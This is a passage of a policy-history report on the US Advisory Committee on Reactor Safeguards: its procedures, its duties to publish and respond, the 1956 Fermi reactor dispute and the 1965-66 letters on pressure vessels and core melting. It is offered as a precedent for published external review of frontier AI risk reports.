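# The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards as a Precedent for Published Review of Frontier AI Risk Reports

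## How the committee works and what the law requires of it

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) is a panel of up to 15 part-time outside experts who advise the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on the safety of nuclear reactors. The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), formed the committee in 1953 by merging two earlier panels, and Congress established it in law in 1957. Its members study the safety case for a proposed reactor, question the company and the NRC's engineers about it, and write a letter with their conclusions. The letter is not binding, but since 1957 the law has given the public a right to read the committee's report on a reactor application.

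The committee's record bears on whether non-binding advice can change safety decisions, and whether publishing the advice makes the difference. A similar question now arises for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies write risk reports, in which they state how dangerous they judge their models to be and why they consider their safeguards sufficient. In an external review, people outside the company assess such a report. Their conclusions do not bind the company, which has no general duty to publish the review or respond to it.

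### From application to decision

The NRC's staff are the career engineers and managers who examine applications in detail. The Commission consists of up to five appointed commissioners, who head the agency and make its final decisions. The applicant is the company asking for a permit, licence or design approval. *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* (Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve, 2026), a Columbia University report whose third author once chaired the NRC, describes the steps an application goes through. Kairos Power's Hermes reactor, which received its construction permit in 2023, is a convenient example.

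Work starts before the company files its application. Applicants typically give the staff a plan of what they intend to submit and when, then send white papers and topical reports. A topical report settles a single technical matter in advance, such as how to qualify a new type of fuel. The committee can choose to review these documents too. In its guidance to members, the ACRS (2024) explains that early review saves everyone time, because members might otherwise object to a method only after the staff have approved it and the applicant has built a safety case on it.

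Then comes the application itself, which the applicant submits under oath or affirmation. For a construction permit it includes a preliminary safety analysis report, with much less technical detail than the final version that the company files when it wants to operate the plant. A reactor on this route therefore comes before the committee twice, once before construction and once before operation. (A combined licence covers both in a single application.)

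The staff's safety evaluation is usually the longest part of the process. In it, the staff determine in writing whether the application meets the safety requirements. The committee receives a nearly finished draft, called the "advanced" safety evaluation report.

A subcommittee may begin meeting before that draft is complete. One member takes the lead, runs the discussion and later drafts the letter. Under the guidance, the subcommittee chair should point out disputed issues, invite public comments, and poll the members at the end on whether the matter should go to the full committee. Members listen to the public's comments but do not answer questions. The five subcommittee meetings on Hermes took about 53 hours in total.

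The full committee meets about ten times a year and revises its draft letters at these meetings, in open session where possible. The lead member reads the draft into the record and the others raise their major comments. After any large revisions, the whole committee edits the text line by line on a screen, taking informal votes on wording to keep things moving. The ACRS calls this process "time consuming and arduous". The staff and the applicant are present throughout but may only correct facts. A typical meeting produces two to four letters, most of them 200 to 350 lines long.

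The committee reports its statutory reviews in letter reports, which go to the Chair of the Commission. Less important letters go to the Executive Director for Operations, the staff's most senior manager. In the Hermes letter report, the members listed novel features of the design and questions that Kairos would have to settle before operation. They recommended that the NRC issue the permit and asked for no changes to the staff's evaluation.

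When the committee recommends action, the staff publish a response describing the changes they will make or explaining why they think none are warranted. They also complete the final safety evaluation, which may include changes the committee asked for. A separate environmental review must also finish before an adjudicatory period with up to two hearings. The Atomic Energy Act requires one of them, although the NRC (2026) has loosened its rules for that hearing by removing two provisions on the environmental findings that the presiding officer had to make. The Commission then decides whether to issue the permit and settles any remaining disagreement between the staff and the committee.

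When the full committee meets, it mainly reviews the regulator's own evaluation of the company's design. The statute directs the committee to review "each application", and its members read the applicant's safety analysis, but the regulator's staff have already tested that analysis against the regulations. Bowen and colleagues describe the committee's approach as top-down and holistic, rather than a repeat of the staff's more compliance-based review.

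The Grand Gulf application in Mississippi shows the difference. The applicant wanted an early site permit, which approves a location before any decision to build. The committee recommended that the staff be more explicit in their evaluation about the danger from explosions in transport accidents on the Mississippi River. The applicant then had to give the staff more information and analysis, and the staff recorded the result in their final evaluation.

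### Members and meetings

The Commission appoints members to four-year terms, and the members choose their own chairman. They are "special government employees" who may work no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. In fiscal year 2023, the committee had 12 members and the equivalent of 23 full-time federal employees supporting them. That year it held 10 full committee meetings and 47 subcommittee meetings and issued 22 reports.

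When a seat falls vacant the agency advertises it. The NRC (2026) published its latest request for résumés in May, with a deadline of 30 July. PolicyRisk's *Join NRC's Unpaid Nuclear Safety Brain Trust* summarises the conditions: about 100 days' work a year, a security clearance, and financial interests that fit federal and NRC rules, which can mean selling shares or giving up contracts and grants. (The word "unpaid" in that title is a mistake. The statute gives members a daily rate and their expenses.)

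The committee needs people from a dozen or so specialities, including accident analysis, nuclear fuels, reactor physics, earthquake engineering, digital control systems, human factors and probabilistic risk assessment. In its January 2026 structure, the ACRS (2026) divided 14 reactor projects among nine lead members, with three going to Walt Kirchner. With so few people and so few days, much depends on one member's judgement of which parts of a design deserve the committee's time, though the full committee reviews decisions on which topical reports to take up.

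According to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* page, the committee is independent of the NRC staff and reports directly to the Commission. This independence matters most when the committee criticises the staff's evaluation. The committee is less independent of the commissioners, because they appoint its members and the statute does not protect members from removal, apart from setting a four-year term.

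The committee expresses opinions only through its letters, so one member's remark in a meeting is not the committee's view. Members aim for consensus when drafting a letter, but a member who disagrees with a major point can write "added comments", which are attached to it. If a member does so, readers outside the NRC can see both the majority's conclusion and the dissenter's reasons.

Most of the committee's meetings are at least partly public. Bowen and colleagues report that over four recent fiscal years, 54.9 per cent were open, 38.4 per cent partly closed and 6.7 per cent closed. A partly closed meeting has an open portion followed by a private session on proprietary information, which is technical or commercial detail the applicant wants to keep from competitors. The committee can also close a meeting to discuss classified or security-sensitive matters. Anyone may ask to make an oral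 statement. In September 2025, when the committee discussed the restart of the Palisades plant in Michigan and the cracks in its steam generator tubes, people from the state called in with their concerns.

These rules come largely from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a general law on outside panels that advise federal agencies. The NRC's regulations under that Act require open meetings unless the agency can justify closing them. In the August 2026 version, however, the definition of an advisory committee excludes meetings of a subcommittee whose recommendations go to its parent committee for review. Subcommittees do most of the ACRS's work, so the general requirement does not cover most of that work. In its July 2026 letter on a proposed overhaul of reactor licensing, *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), the ACRS acknowledges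 help from "a number of closed Subcommittee Engagements". The meeting shares above therefore partly reflect the committee's choices, which could change.

Proprietary information also affects how members write. In many cases the applicant sees a draft of the letter before the full committee meets, to check that it contains no proprietary information. The members then reword any proprietary passages if they can, so that the lead author can read the letter aloud in open session. The applicant therefore sees criticism of its own reactor early, but it may offer only factual corrections, which keeps the process from becoming a negotiation.

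A company that wants the NRC to withhold a document must normally support the request with an affidavit. Such requests have recently become easier to make. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice*, a law firm's summary of a November 2025 rule, explains that the NRC stopped asking whether disclosure would substantially harm the owner's competitive position. An August 2026 rule removed the need to describe any harm. It was a direct final rule, which takes effect without further steps unless the agency receives significant adverse comments. Even when the Commission accepts that material is confidential, it must weigh the owner's interest against the public's right to know the basis for a decision.

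### Referral, publication and response

This arrangement involves three duties that are easy to confuse. A duty to refer requires certain matters to go to the reviewers whether or not the decision-maker wants a review. A duty to publish requires the reviewers' report to be made public. A duty to respond requires the recipient of a recommendation to say in writing what it will do about it, and why. For the ACRS, these duties differ in source and scope.

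| Duty | What it covers | Source | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer | Construction permits and operating licences for commercial and testing reactors | Section 182b of the Atomic Energy Act | Congress |
| Refer | Licence renewals | NRC regulation, 10 CFR 54.25 | The Commission |
| Publish | Committee reports on the applications it reviews | Section 182b | Congress |
| Respond | Recommendations to start a rulemaking | NRC regulation, 10 CFR 2.809(a) | The Commission |
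| Respond | All other recommendations | Practice | The Commission or the staff |

Section 29 of the Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards; composition; tenure; duties; compensation*, creates the committee, limits it to 15 members and sets their terms. The committee must review and report on the safety studies and licence applications sent to it. It must also advise the Commission on the hazards of proposed or existing reactors and on whether proposed safety standards are adequate, and take on any other duties the Commission requests. The section does not require anyone to publish this advice or respond to it.

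Section 182b, part of the U.S. Code's *License applications* provision, governs referral and publication. It requires the committee to review every application for a construction permit or operating licence for a commercial power reactor, a research and development reactor with an industrial or commercial purpose, or a testing facility. Other applications go to the committee only if the Commission refers them. The same has been true of amendments to existing permits and licences since 1962, when Congress stopped requiring the committee to review them all.

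The same provision requires the committee to submit a report on each application it reviews, to be "made part of the record of the application and available to the public". Congress added this requirement after the AEC withheld an unfavourable report on a reactor planned in Michigan. The text makes an exception only for security classification, not for trade secrets, which helps explain why members take such care to write letters that need no redactions.

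The publication clause covers only reports on applications. A letter on a hazard common to many reactors, or on a proposed rule, is advice under Section 29. Public access to such letters depends on the Federal Advisory Committee Act and on the NRC's own rules and practices. The clause also sets no deadline and does not require the Commission to act on the reports it receives.

NRC regulations require referral to the committee in more cases than the statute does. NRC's *Referral to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)*, 10 CFR 52.87, requires the Commission to send the committee a copy of each combined licence application and the committee to report on the parts that concern safety. NRC's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, 10 CFR 54.25, does the same for licence renewal applications and makes any resulting report public. Bowen and colleagues describe the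 referral of standard reactor designs as required "by statute", but the provision they cite, 10 CFR 52.53, is an NRC regulation. The distinction matters because the Commission can repeal its own regulations without going to Congress, and in November 2026 it issued a rule to cut the committee's work back towards the statutory minimum.

The committee's freedom to choose its own subjects is likewise set out in a regulation but not expressly in Section 29 or Section 182b. In July 2026, 10 CFR 1.13 still allowed the committee to review generic safety matters on its own initiative, according to *Panels, Boards, and Committees* in the eCFR, the official online edition of the regulations.

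Neither section includes a duty to respond. The closest provision is the NRC's *Participation by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, 10 CFR 2.809, which the agency adopted in April 1981, two years after the Three Mile Island accident. Under paragraph (a), the committee may recommend that the Commission start a rulemaking in a particular area. The Commission then has 90 days to reply in writing, stating whether it intends to implement, study or defer action on the recommendation. If it rejects or defers the recommendation, it must give its reasons. Both the recommendation and the reply go on the NRC's website.

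This duty to respond comes with a deadline and a requirement for reasons, but it applies only to recommendations to begin making a rule. It does not cover a recommendation that the staff redo a calculation for one plant or that an applicant test a valve. Read literally, it also lets the Commission reply, without giving reasons, that it will study the matter. The website posting follows the Commission's reply, so the paragraph itself does not require the recommendation to be made public while the commissioners are still considering it. Paragraph (b) requires the staff to give the committee a chance to advise on nuclear safety rules already under development, but it does not require anyone to answer the advice.

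The NRC's recent revisions of Part 2 of its rules, which contains 2.809, left that regulation in place. Morgan Lewis' list of the provisions that the agency rescinded in November 2025 covers evidence, military and foreign affairs hearings and confidential information, but not 2.809. A week later, NRC's *The Sunset Rule* (2025) put conditional expiry dates on three sets of procedures in Part 2 that the agency had never used or had not used since the 1970s, and 2.809 was not among them. The August 2026 rule changed only two sections of Part 2, on withholding information and on public comment periods.

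The 90-day reply may not last. The rule of November 2026 also amends Part 2, and is due to take effect on 1 February 2027 unless significant adverse comments force the NRC to withdraw it. *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter article, lists the reply among the additions to the committee's statutory role that the agency is now trimming. The article is weak evidence about the exact change because it is inaccurate in places. For example, it attributes the power to start generic studies to 2.809(a), but that power is in 10 CFR 1.13. Still, no statute requires the reply, so the Commission is free to drop it.

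The law and regulations do not require the NRC to answer every letter from the committee, although it is often said that they do. Replying nonetheless seems to be a strong practice. The ACRS's guidance is written on the assumption that the NRC "will formally respond to each letter", so members add a sentence when they do *not* need a reply. Bowen and colleagues found that the staff published responses to the committee's reports on eight combined licence projects, even where the committee had made no recommendations and the response only acknowledged this. The guidance gives no legal source for the expectation and sets no deadline for the staff. The practice has more day-to-day effect than the regulation because it covers ordinary letters about particular reactors, but the NRC could let it lapse without amending any law or rule.

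## The Fermi reactor, 1956: advice withheld and then made public by law

The AEC began taking outside advice on reactor accidents in June 1947, when the government still owned every reactor in the country. It appointed a Reactor Safeguard Committee of nuclear experts, chaired by the physicist Edward Teller. According to *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), Teller asked the designers of each reactor to imagine its worst possible accident and show that their safety equipment would prevent it. The members then tried to think of something worse. If they came up with a plausible accident that the designers had missed, they judged the analysis inadequate. Hardly anyone had experience of running reactors, so these reviews were theoretical. The committee's first engineer thought that safeguards should rest on experience instead, and he resigned after one meeting.

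Teller recalled that some of his friends called the panel the "Committee for Reactor Prevention". The commissioners liked its frankness but considered it their own responsibility to weigh safety against the AEC's other aims. In 1950 the agency set up a second panel, the Industrial Committee on Reactor Location Problems, to study proposed reactor sites, including the number of people nearby and the value of their property. The two panels' work overlapped, and in July 1953 the AEC merged them into the ACRS.

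No statute mentioned the new committee. The AEC had created it, chose what to send it and kept its reports. This control mattered more after the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which allowed private companies to run reactors and required the AEC both to encourage the industry and to regulate it. Commissioner Willard Libby worried in 1955 that the benefits of atomic energy would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". The AEC had no full-time staff for evaluating reactor hazards until April 1955, so it still relied heavily on its part-time advisers when a difficult private application arrived.

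### The application and the committee's report

The Power Reactor Development Company (PRDC), a group of utilities that included Detroit Edison, wanted to build a reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, on Lake Erie. Detroit and Toledo were both within 30 miles, according to Nuclear News' *The enduring legacy of ACRS* (2023). The design was a fast breeder, which uses fast-moving neutrons and makes more nuclear fuel than it consumes. Liquid sodium would cool the reactor. The company named the plant after the physicist Enrico Fermi.

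Company officials began meeting members of the committee in March 1955, ten months before they applied for a permit. A subcommittee of three, led by Harvey Brooks of Harvard, was fairly encouraging at first and was prepared to accept the site without requiring the company to build a prototype somewhere remote. The full committee was more doubtful when it met in June. It did not object to the site's water, weather or earthquake risk, but it pointed out that nobody had tested the company's safety calculations by experiment.

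On 29 November 1955, an experiment went wrong on a similar reactor, the AEC's small Experimental Breeder Reactor-I (EBR-I) in Idaho. In a stable reactor, the chain reaction weakens as the core heats up, so the reactor partly regulates itself. Under some conditions, EBR-I had shown a positive temperature coefficient, meaning that heat strengthened the reaction, which produced more heat. Scientists were investigating this when an operator misunderstood an order and began lowering the control rods with a slow motor. The chief scientist hit the fast shutdown control. The episode took two seconds, and part of the core melted. Analysts later blamed fuel rods that had bent in the heat, but in mid-1956 the committee did not yet consider the cause established.

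PRDC applied for its construction permit in January 1956. In March, one of its physicists described three hypothetical accidents to the subcommittee. In the first, the sodium boiled away and the surrounding material squeezed the core, releasing as much energy as five tons of TNT. He had not yet calculated the energy from the other two. In one of these, melted fuel collected at the bottom of the reactor, and then the rest of the core fell on top of it.

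The full committee met on 3 June, and its chairman, Rogers McCullough, sent the AEC's general manager a letter dated 6 June. The members knew of no facts or calculations showing that the reactor would be unsafe at Lagoona Beach, but they wrote that there was "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that it could operate there without public hazard. They doubted that research would answer their questions by the time the company wanted to start the reactor, and they urged the AEC to expand its own programme. They asked for a clear demonstration that the design could not have a temperature coefficient like EBR-I's, and for evidence that the containment would hold if the core melted. They also wanted more emphasis on EBR-II, a larger experimental reactor that would be the nearest thing to a prototype.

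The members did not advise the AEC to refuse the permit. Brooks told the staff on 21 June that the letter was a compromise between more and less optimistic members. He put his own confidence in the proposed research at about 95 per cent, while some colleagues' was as low as 50. He thought the committee should take the most conservative position on the possible hazard and leave the commissioners to decide how much risk the programme was worth. He then wrote a letter about the lack of a prototype, which he considered the one serious safety argument against a licence. He wrote that new technology always produced surprises, many in "matters of apparently trivial detail", and that the main purpose of a prototype was to make such surprises less likely.

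### One commissioner's disclosure

The public learned of the report through a dispute about money. Clarence Cannon, who chaired the House Appropriations Committee, wanted the government to build power reactors itself. On 28 June 1956 he accused the AEC of leaving the work to private companies that were making little progress. The AEC had not yet decided whether to grant PRDC the permit when its chairman, Lewis Strauss, replied that PRDC would break ground on 8 August and that he would attend the ceremony.

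Thomas Murray, another commissioner, testified the next day and read the committee's conclusions into the record. Cannon's subcommittee had cut the AEC's request for research money from $55 million to $15 million, and Murray used the unanswered safety questions to argue for restoring the money. On the same day he took the matter to Senator Clinton Anderson, chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, through which Congress oversaw the AEC. Anderson recalled in his memoirs that Murray expected the agency to ignore the warning and grant the permit. Murray and Strauss clashed often, and Mazuzan and Walker think this probably influenced him too.

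Anderson demanded the full report. When the other commissioners discussed his request on 11 July, Harold Price, who ran the licensing division, told them that he had read the letter quite differently after talking to committee members. He saw this as a reason why "documents like this ought to be privileged". Two days later the AEC sent the report to Anderson's Joint Committee and asked it to keep the contents "administratively confidential". The Joint Committee returned the report the same day. Michigan's governor, G. Mennen Williams, also asked for a copy. The AEC refused, but offered him the company's public application documents and a meeting about safety.

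The AEC could no longer defend keeping the report secret after the commissioners learned in October that Price had given the company a copy in mid-June. They had withheld it from Congress and a state governor as an internal document. They released it on 9 October, two months after the company received its permit, and admitted that their request for confidentiality had been "a mistake".

### The vote on the permit

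Price's staff had reviewed each of the committee's points. They agreed that there was not enough information to guarantee safe operation, and that getting the answers might take longer than the company planned. But they thought the problems could be solved, and that the containment would hold in the worst accident they considered credible. PRDC had helped by amending its application on 11 July to promise many of the tests the committee wanted.

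The commissioners voted on 2 August. (Mazuzan and Walker give "Thursday, 1 August", but that Thursday was the 2nd, as Bowen and colleagues have it.) Murray asked McCullough whether the committee's views had changed since June. McCullough said they had not, so Murray announced that he opposed the permit. Strauss, Libby and Harold Vance voted for it. The fifth commissioner, John von Neumann, was ill. Vance acknowledged that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit before it was satisfied about safety, but argued that waiting might delay an important programme and that the chances of solving the problems were very good. Murray asked for the press release to mention that the vote was split, but the others refused.

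A week later, McCullough told his colleagues that "the Commission has not gone against the advice of the Committee". The AEC had tied the project to further research on fast reactors, and he called the result "temporarily a happy solution". In its letter, the committee had described what nobody knew and what research would help, and had left the commissioners to decide whether to build in the meantime.

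The report did affect the permit, though it is hard to say how much of that effect was due to Murray. PRDC's promise of new tests was plainly a response to the report, but the company had received its copy from Price about two weeks before Murray spoke and might have made the same promise without the publicity. The clearest effect of the publicity on the permit itself was the word "conditional", which Vance wanted the AEC to use because people were already questioning the reactor's safety, although the agency's regulations made every such permit conditional anyway.

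### The argument over publication

Anderson accused the AEC of "star chamber" proceedings and ordered his staff to study its licensing procedures. One question was whether the agency should publish all reports on reactor safety. David Toll, the staff lawyer who did the study, asked for the committee's reports on two other reactors, and the AEC resisted for more than two months.

Several of the officials' arguments that autumn were about candour. Price predicted that safety reports would be less frank if their writers expected publication. Libby thought that good people might leave the committee if the public could find out what each member had said. Price also considered the reports unsuitable for the public because they were "written by technical men for the use of technical men". Strauss was more concerned about precedent. He feared that giving Congress this advice would make it harder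 for the AEC to withhold advice on other subjects, such as weapons testing.

The committee's members were also reluctant. When McCullough telephoned them in November 1956, they agreed that Toll should have the reports he had asked for, but a majority did not want such releases to become customary. The members would probably not have chosen the publication rule in the later law, which was meant to strengthen the committee's independence.

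At first Vance wanted more experience before the AEC settled on a policy. By late November he was arguing that many Americans thought the agency needlessly secretive, and that the average layman cared more about the committee's opinion than about the scientific facts behind it. If the AEC withheld these reports, people would have only its own word that a reactor was safe. The Commission let Toll have the reports but insisted that this set no precedent. In December it began publishing a staff memorandum on each proposed permit, hoping that Congress would then see no need to legislate. The memorandum gave the staff's reasons for finding an application satisfactory, but not the committee's own words.

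Toll's study came out in March 1957. According to Bowen and colleagues, the congressional staff replied to the concern about candour that it was unreasonable to expect the committee to alter the substance of its findings merely because the public would read them. The staff added that a published report would give lawyers a proper basis for cross-examining witnesses at any hearing.

Three trade unions had challenged the Fermi permit, and at a hearing then in progress their lawyer, Benjamin Sigal, questioned four members of the committee, including McCullough and Brooks, about the letter of 6 June. All four publicly stood by it, while pointing out that research had progressed since then. This is some evidence that experts will repeat in public what they have written in private, although by the time of the hearing it would have been embarrassing to back away from the letter. It does not show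 that they would have written the same letter if they had expected it to be published.

The Joint Committee heard outside witnesses on 25 to 27 March. Charles Haugh, an executive at the insurer Liberty Mutual, called the advisory committee's work extremely useful and wanted it to continue. Francis McCune of General Electric, which built reactors, favoured publication but wanted Congress to think carefully about how the advisory committee's role differed from the staff's. Hubert Yount, also of Liberty Mutual, supported the bill's aims but worried that reports could become publicly controversial and that experts might then decline to serve. The American Public Power Association, which represented publicly owned utilities, argued that people living near a planned reactor needed a disinterested expert opinion to make up their own minds. It cited the Fermi case as an example and described the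 AEC's attitude as a "paternalistic philosophy" that had no place in a democracy.

Yount's worry was reasonable, since the members were part-timers with other careers to protect. The committee has still found members throughout nearly 70 years of publication, so the rule did not make recruitment impossible. The history has no figures on how many good candidates the rule deterred.

### What Public Law 85-256 changed

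The publication rule became law as part of a bill about insurance. Private insurers would not cover the full cost of a major reactor accident, and the Price-Anderson bill committed the government to pay damages above what they would cover. The industry badly wanted the bill, and McCune told Congress that General Electric would stop work on the Dresden plant in Illinois if it did not pass. Anderson persuaded his colleagues to add his proposals about the advisory committee to the bill.

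The AEC still disliked them. Its general manager, Kenneth Fields, warned the commissioners about heavier workloads, less candid reports and slower licensing, but recommended that they support the bill anyway. They did, and so accepted publication, because they wanted the bill's insurance provisions. Their support in 1957 therefore does not show that the arguments about candour had persuaded them.

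In the House, Representative Chet Holifield proposed going further, with an amendment that would have barred the AEC from issuing a licence if the committee's report was adverse. He said this "would give the Reactor Committee some teeth". The House rejected the amendment overwhelmingly. In effect, Congress chose to make the committee's advice public but not binding on the AEC. President Eisenhower signed the bill on 2 September 1957.

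Under *Pub. Law 85-256* (1957), the AEC could no longer abolish the committee, choose which power reactor applications it reviewed, or withhold the committee's unclassified reports on them from the public. The law also required the AEC to hold a hearing, with 30 days' notice, on every application for a power or testing reactor, even if no one had requested one. Opponents of a permit could now use the committee's report at the hearing.

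If this law had been in force in 1956, Governor Williams could have read the committee's report in the public record without Murray's help. He might not have been able to read it before the vote, though, because the law set no deadline.

### The courts, the committee's second opinion and the accident

The unions had petitioned the AEC on 31 August 1956, after Anderson and Holifield encouraged them to act. The dispute was openly political, since it was an election year, the unions favoured public power, and Strauss was a Republican appointee who championed private industry. But the unions' legal case rested on the serious question of whether the AEC had to be as sure of a reactor's safety before construction as before operation. The committee's letter showed that in 1956 the AEC was not as sure of the Fermi reactor's safety as it would have to be before operation.

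The unions' first success was in Congress. In 1957, while its hearing on the permit was still going on, the AEC agreed to give PRDC up to $4.45 million worth of research and other help. Walter Reuther of the car workers' union objected, quoting advisory committee members' testimony from the hearing. The unions would have had much less to quote without Murray's disclosure. The Joint Committee refused to authorise the money for PRDC. Citing the same testimony, it approved $1.5 million for fast breeder research in the AEC's own laboratories, close to what the advisory committee had asked for in June 1956.

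The AEC upheld the permit in December 1958 and again in May 1959, while construction continued. Two of the commissioners wrote in the first decision that the company would get no operating licence until it had answered the committee's questions to the Commission's satisfaction. A federal appeals court declared the permit illegal in June 1960, by two votes to one. A year later the Supreme Court reversed that ruling by seven to two and held that the AEC could leave its definitive finding on safety until the operating stage. Justice William Douglas wrote in dissent that once a company had spent millions on a plant, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant".

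The committee returned to the reactor in 1962, when PRDC applied to run it at up to 1 megawatt of heat, out of a planned 200. The committee's *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* (1962) said that new data had removed the reservations in its letters of 1955 and 1956. It cited experience with fast reactors in Britain and the Soviet Union and with two new cores in EBR-I, along with better information on temperature coefficients, the containment and bending in the core. It cited no operating experience from EBR-II, whose results Brooks had wanted to see first. The report concluded that the reactor could run at the requested power without undue hazard, and that some safety equipment needed for higher power could wait.

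On 5 October 1966 some of the fuel melted, but nobody was hurt. A loose piece of zirconium plate inside the reactor vessel had blocked the flow of sodium to part of the core.

The accident was therefore different from the one that had most worried the committee in 1956. The members had feared that the reactor might share EBR-I's instability and speed up as it got hotter. Research had since satisfied them on that point, and a blocked coolant channel is a separate problem. Their questions about what melted fuel would do and whether the containment would hold were still relevant, because they matter however the melting starts. But the members had withdrawn their reservations on these points in 1962, so the AEC was not defying any standing objection from the committee in 1966.

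In his letter about surprises, Brooks came much closer to anticipating the accident, since a loose piece of metal is the sort of apparently trivial detail he had in mind. But his warning was general enough to fit many possible accidents, and he said himself that it applied to all industrial reactor programmes. A prototype would have exposed this fault only if it had contained the same part and the part had come loose there first.

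Repairs and reviews took more than three years. In December 1969, the committee's chairman advised the AEC that the reactor could run again at up to 200 megawatts without undue risk to the public (Hanauer, 1969). It restarted in 1970 and closed permanently in 1972.

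## Pressure vessels and core melting, 1965 to 1973: one letter published, one never sent

The 1957 publication rule covered only the committee's reports on applications, but some hazards that worried the members were common to many reactors. In 1965 and 1966 they drafted letters to the AEC about two of these hazards. The agency released the one about pressure vessels bursting, but the members held back the one about reactor cores melting because the commissioners asked them to.

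### The letter of November 1965

A pressure vessel is the thick steel container that holds a reactor's core and cooling water. The containment is a much larger sealed structure around the vessel, meant to keep radioactive material in after an accident. In *Containing the Atom*, a history sponsored by the NRC, Walker (1992) explains that designers did not plan for a burst vessel because they thought it could not credibly happen. If a vessel burst, the core could lose its coolant, and pieces of steel might fly through the containment wall.

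Industrial pressure vessels had a good safety record, but inspectors examined them regularly, and nobody was yet doing this for reactor vessels. Researchers had also only begun to study how radiation affects steel. According to Nuclear News, a very large heat exchanger failed during a test in 1964, near the temperature below which steel cracks suddenly instead of stretching.

These doubts came up in the review of Dresden 2, a 715-megawatt plant planned for rural Illinois and much larger than any reactor then licensed. David Okrent, a committee member and physicist at Argonne National Laboratory, questioned General Electric, the plant's builder. A company representative conceded that the containment could survive a partial break in the vessel but not "a complete break". The members disagreed about whether a complete break was possible. They decided to support the permit and to write separately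 to Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, about vessels in general. Dresden was far from any large city, and they did not want other companies to cite its approval as a precedent for urban sites.

In *Reactor Pressure Vessels* (24 November 1965), the committee agreed with the industry that a pressure vessel was very unlikely to fail suddenly. It asked manufacturers and the AEC to make such a failure even less likely through better stress analysis, more inspection and more research on how cracks grow. It also asked for designs that would limit the harm if a vessel burst. These might include a containment that could stop flying fragments, or a cooling system that would keep working after the vessel had moved and split. The members did not think existing reactors posed an undue hazard, but they expected such designs to become "desirable, even prudent" as reactors grew and moved closer to cities.

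The AEC released the letter with a statement of its own attached, which it had never done before. The agency promised to speed up safety research and said that case-by-case review would meanwhile keep each reactor safe. Companies were openly hostile. One industry representative complained, "We always have to prove—they can just think, opine." A spokesman for Babcock and Wilcox, which made reactor vessels, believed the possibility of a massive failure was already zero.

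The committee informally urged manufacturers to improve inspection, but they gave it little encouragement. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers agreed to re-examine its 1963 code for nuclear vessels, but nobody knew how long that would take, so the committee asked the AEC's staff to set stricter standards. The staff warned companies to design plants so that inspectors could look for cracks during the vessel's working life. In August 1967 the AEC published detailed criteria for designing, making and testing vessels. It called them guidelines but used them to judge applications. The society eventually adopted a number of them in its code. By July 1968 the committee was satisfied that vessels had become much more reliable.

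The committee had less success with its request for designs that could withstand a burst vessel. The staff largely ignored it because they did not expect to allow reactors in cities and thought that any new safeguard would have to apply to every plant. There was some progress at Indian Point 2, a large reactor planned about 30 miles from New York City. In its *Report on Indian Point Nuclear Generating Unit No. 2* (1966), the committee welcomed concrete shielding that would protect the containment from fragments even if the vessel split lengthwise. Two years later, members drafted a letter to Seaborg saying that reactors near cities still needed substantial further measures. They never sent it, and Walker found no explanation. Okrent made the same point in comments attached to the committee's report on the Zion plant in Illinois.

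It is hard to say how much of the improvement in vessels was due to publication. Publishing the letter warned every manufacturer at once, as Okrent and others had wanted. But the companies resisted until the staff, who agreed with the committee about inspection, made it a condition of a permit.

### Why larger reactors changed the problem

A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay. Just after shutdown, this decay heat is about 6 or 7 per cent of full power. Indian Point 2 was to produce 2,758 megawatts of heat at full power, so its decay heat would start at well over 150 megawatts. If a large pipe broke and the cooling water escaped, the plant would need a new supply of water very quickly to keep the fuel from melting.

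Engineers had expected the containment of earlier, smaller reactors to hold even if the whole core melted. Radioactive material would then escape only if something unrelated also went wrong, such as someone leaving a door open. Jordan's *Book Reviews* (1983) describes how Okrent, for his history *Nuclear Reactor Safety*, later searched the records for when this view changed. The committee still treated a melted core and a failed containment as independent events in its minutes from November 1965. By June 1966, a subcommittee was asking what a large amount of molten fuel would do to the containment.

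Decay heat rises in proportion to a reactor's power. A containment's ability to withstand heat and pressure depends partly on its volume, and manufacturers had not enlarged their containments to match the new, more powerful reactors. If cooling failed, fuel from a large core might melt through the bottom of the vessel and then through the concrete floor beneath it. Engineers called this the "China syndrome", because the fuel would be heading towards China. The molten fuel might also break the containment by causing a steam or chemical explosion.

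Nobody had a proven way to stop a large mass of molten fuel, so attention turned to keeping the fuel from melting. The emergency core cooling system is meant to do this, using pumps, tanks and pipes to flood or spray the core when the normal coolant is lost. Engineers had very little evidence about how well such systems would work in a real accident.

The new worry interrupted two reviews that had looked routine. Dresden 3 was to be identical to Dresden 2, and one member had expected "a very easy time" with it. Indian Point 2 would be three times as large as the reactor already on its site. When the committee asked what would happen if the core melted, neither the plants' future owners nor the manufacturers had a satisfactory answer. General Electric agreed to add a high-volume flooding system at Dresden 3 and make equivalent changes at Dresden 2. For Indian Point 2, Westinghouse offered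 to put a water-cooled steel tank under the vessel to catch molten fuel, though it did not consider this a proven safeguard. The committee wanted more flow from the plant's emergency cooling system and asked to review the final design before construction made changes impractical.

The committee supported the Dresden and Indian Point permits in reports dated 16 August 1966. The *Report on Dresden Nuclear Power Station* (1966) said that the cooling systems had "a high probability of guarding against core meltdown" but might fail together in certain unlikely ways. Neither report said that a melted core might break through the containment. The licensing board that heard the Indian Point case noticed that the committee's requests showed a concern missing from its earlier reports. The committee had explained that concern more fully in a draft letter that the board did not have.

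### The draft of August 1966

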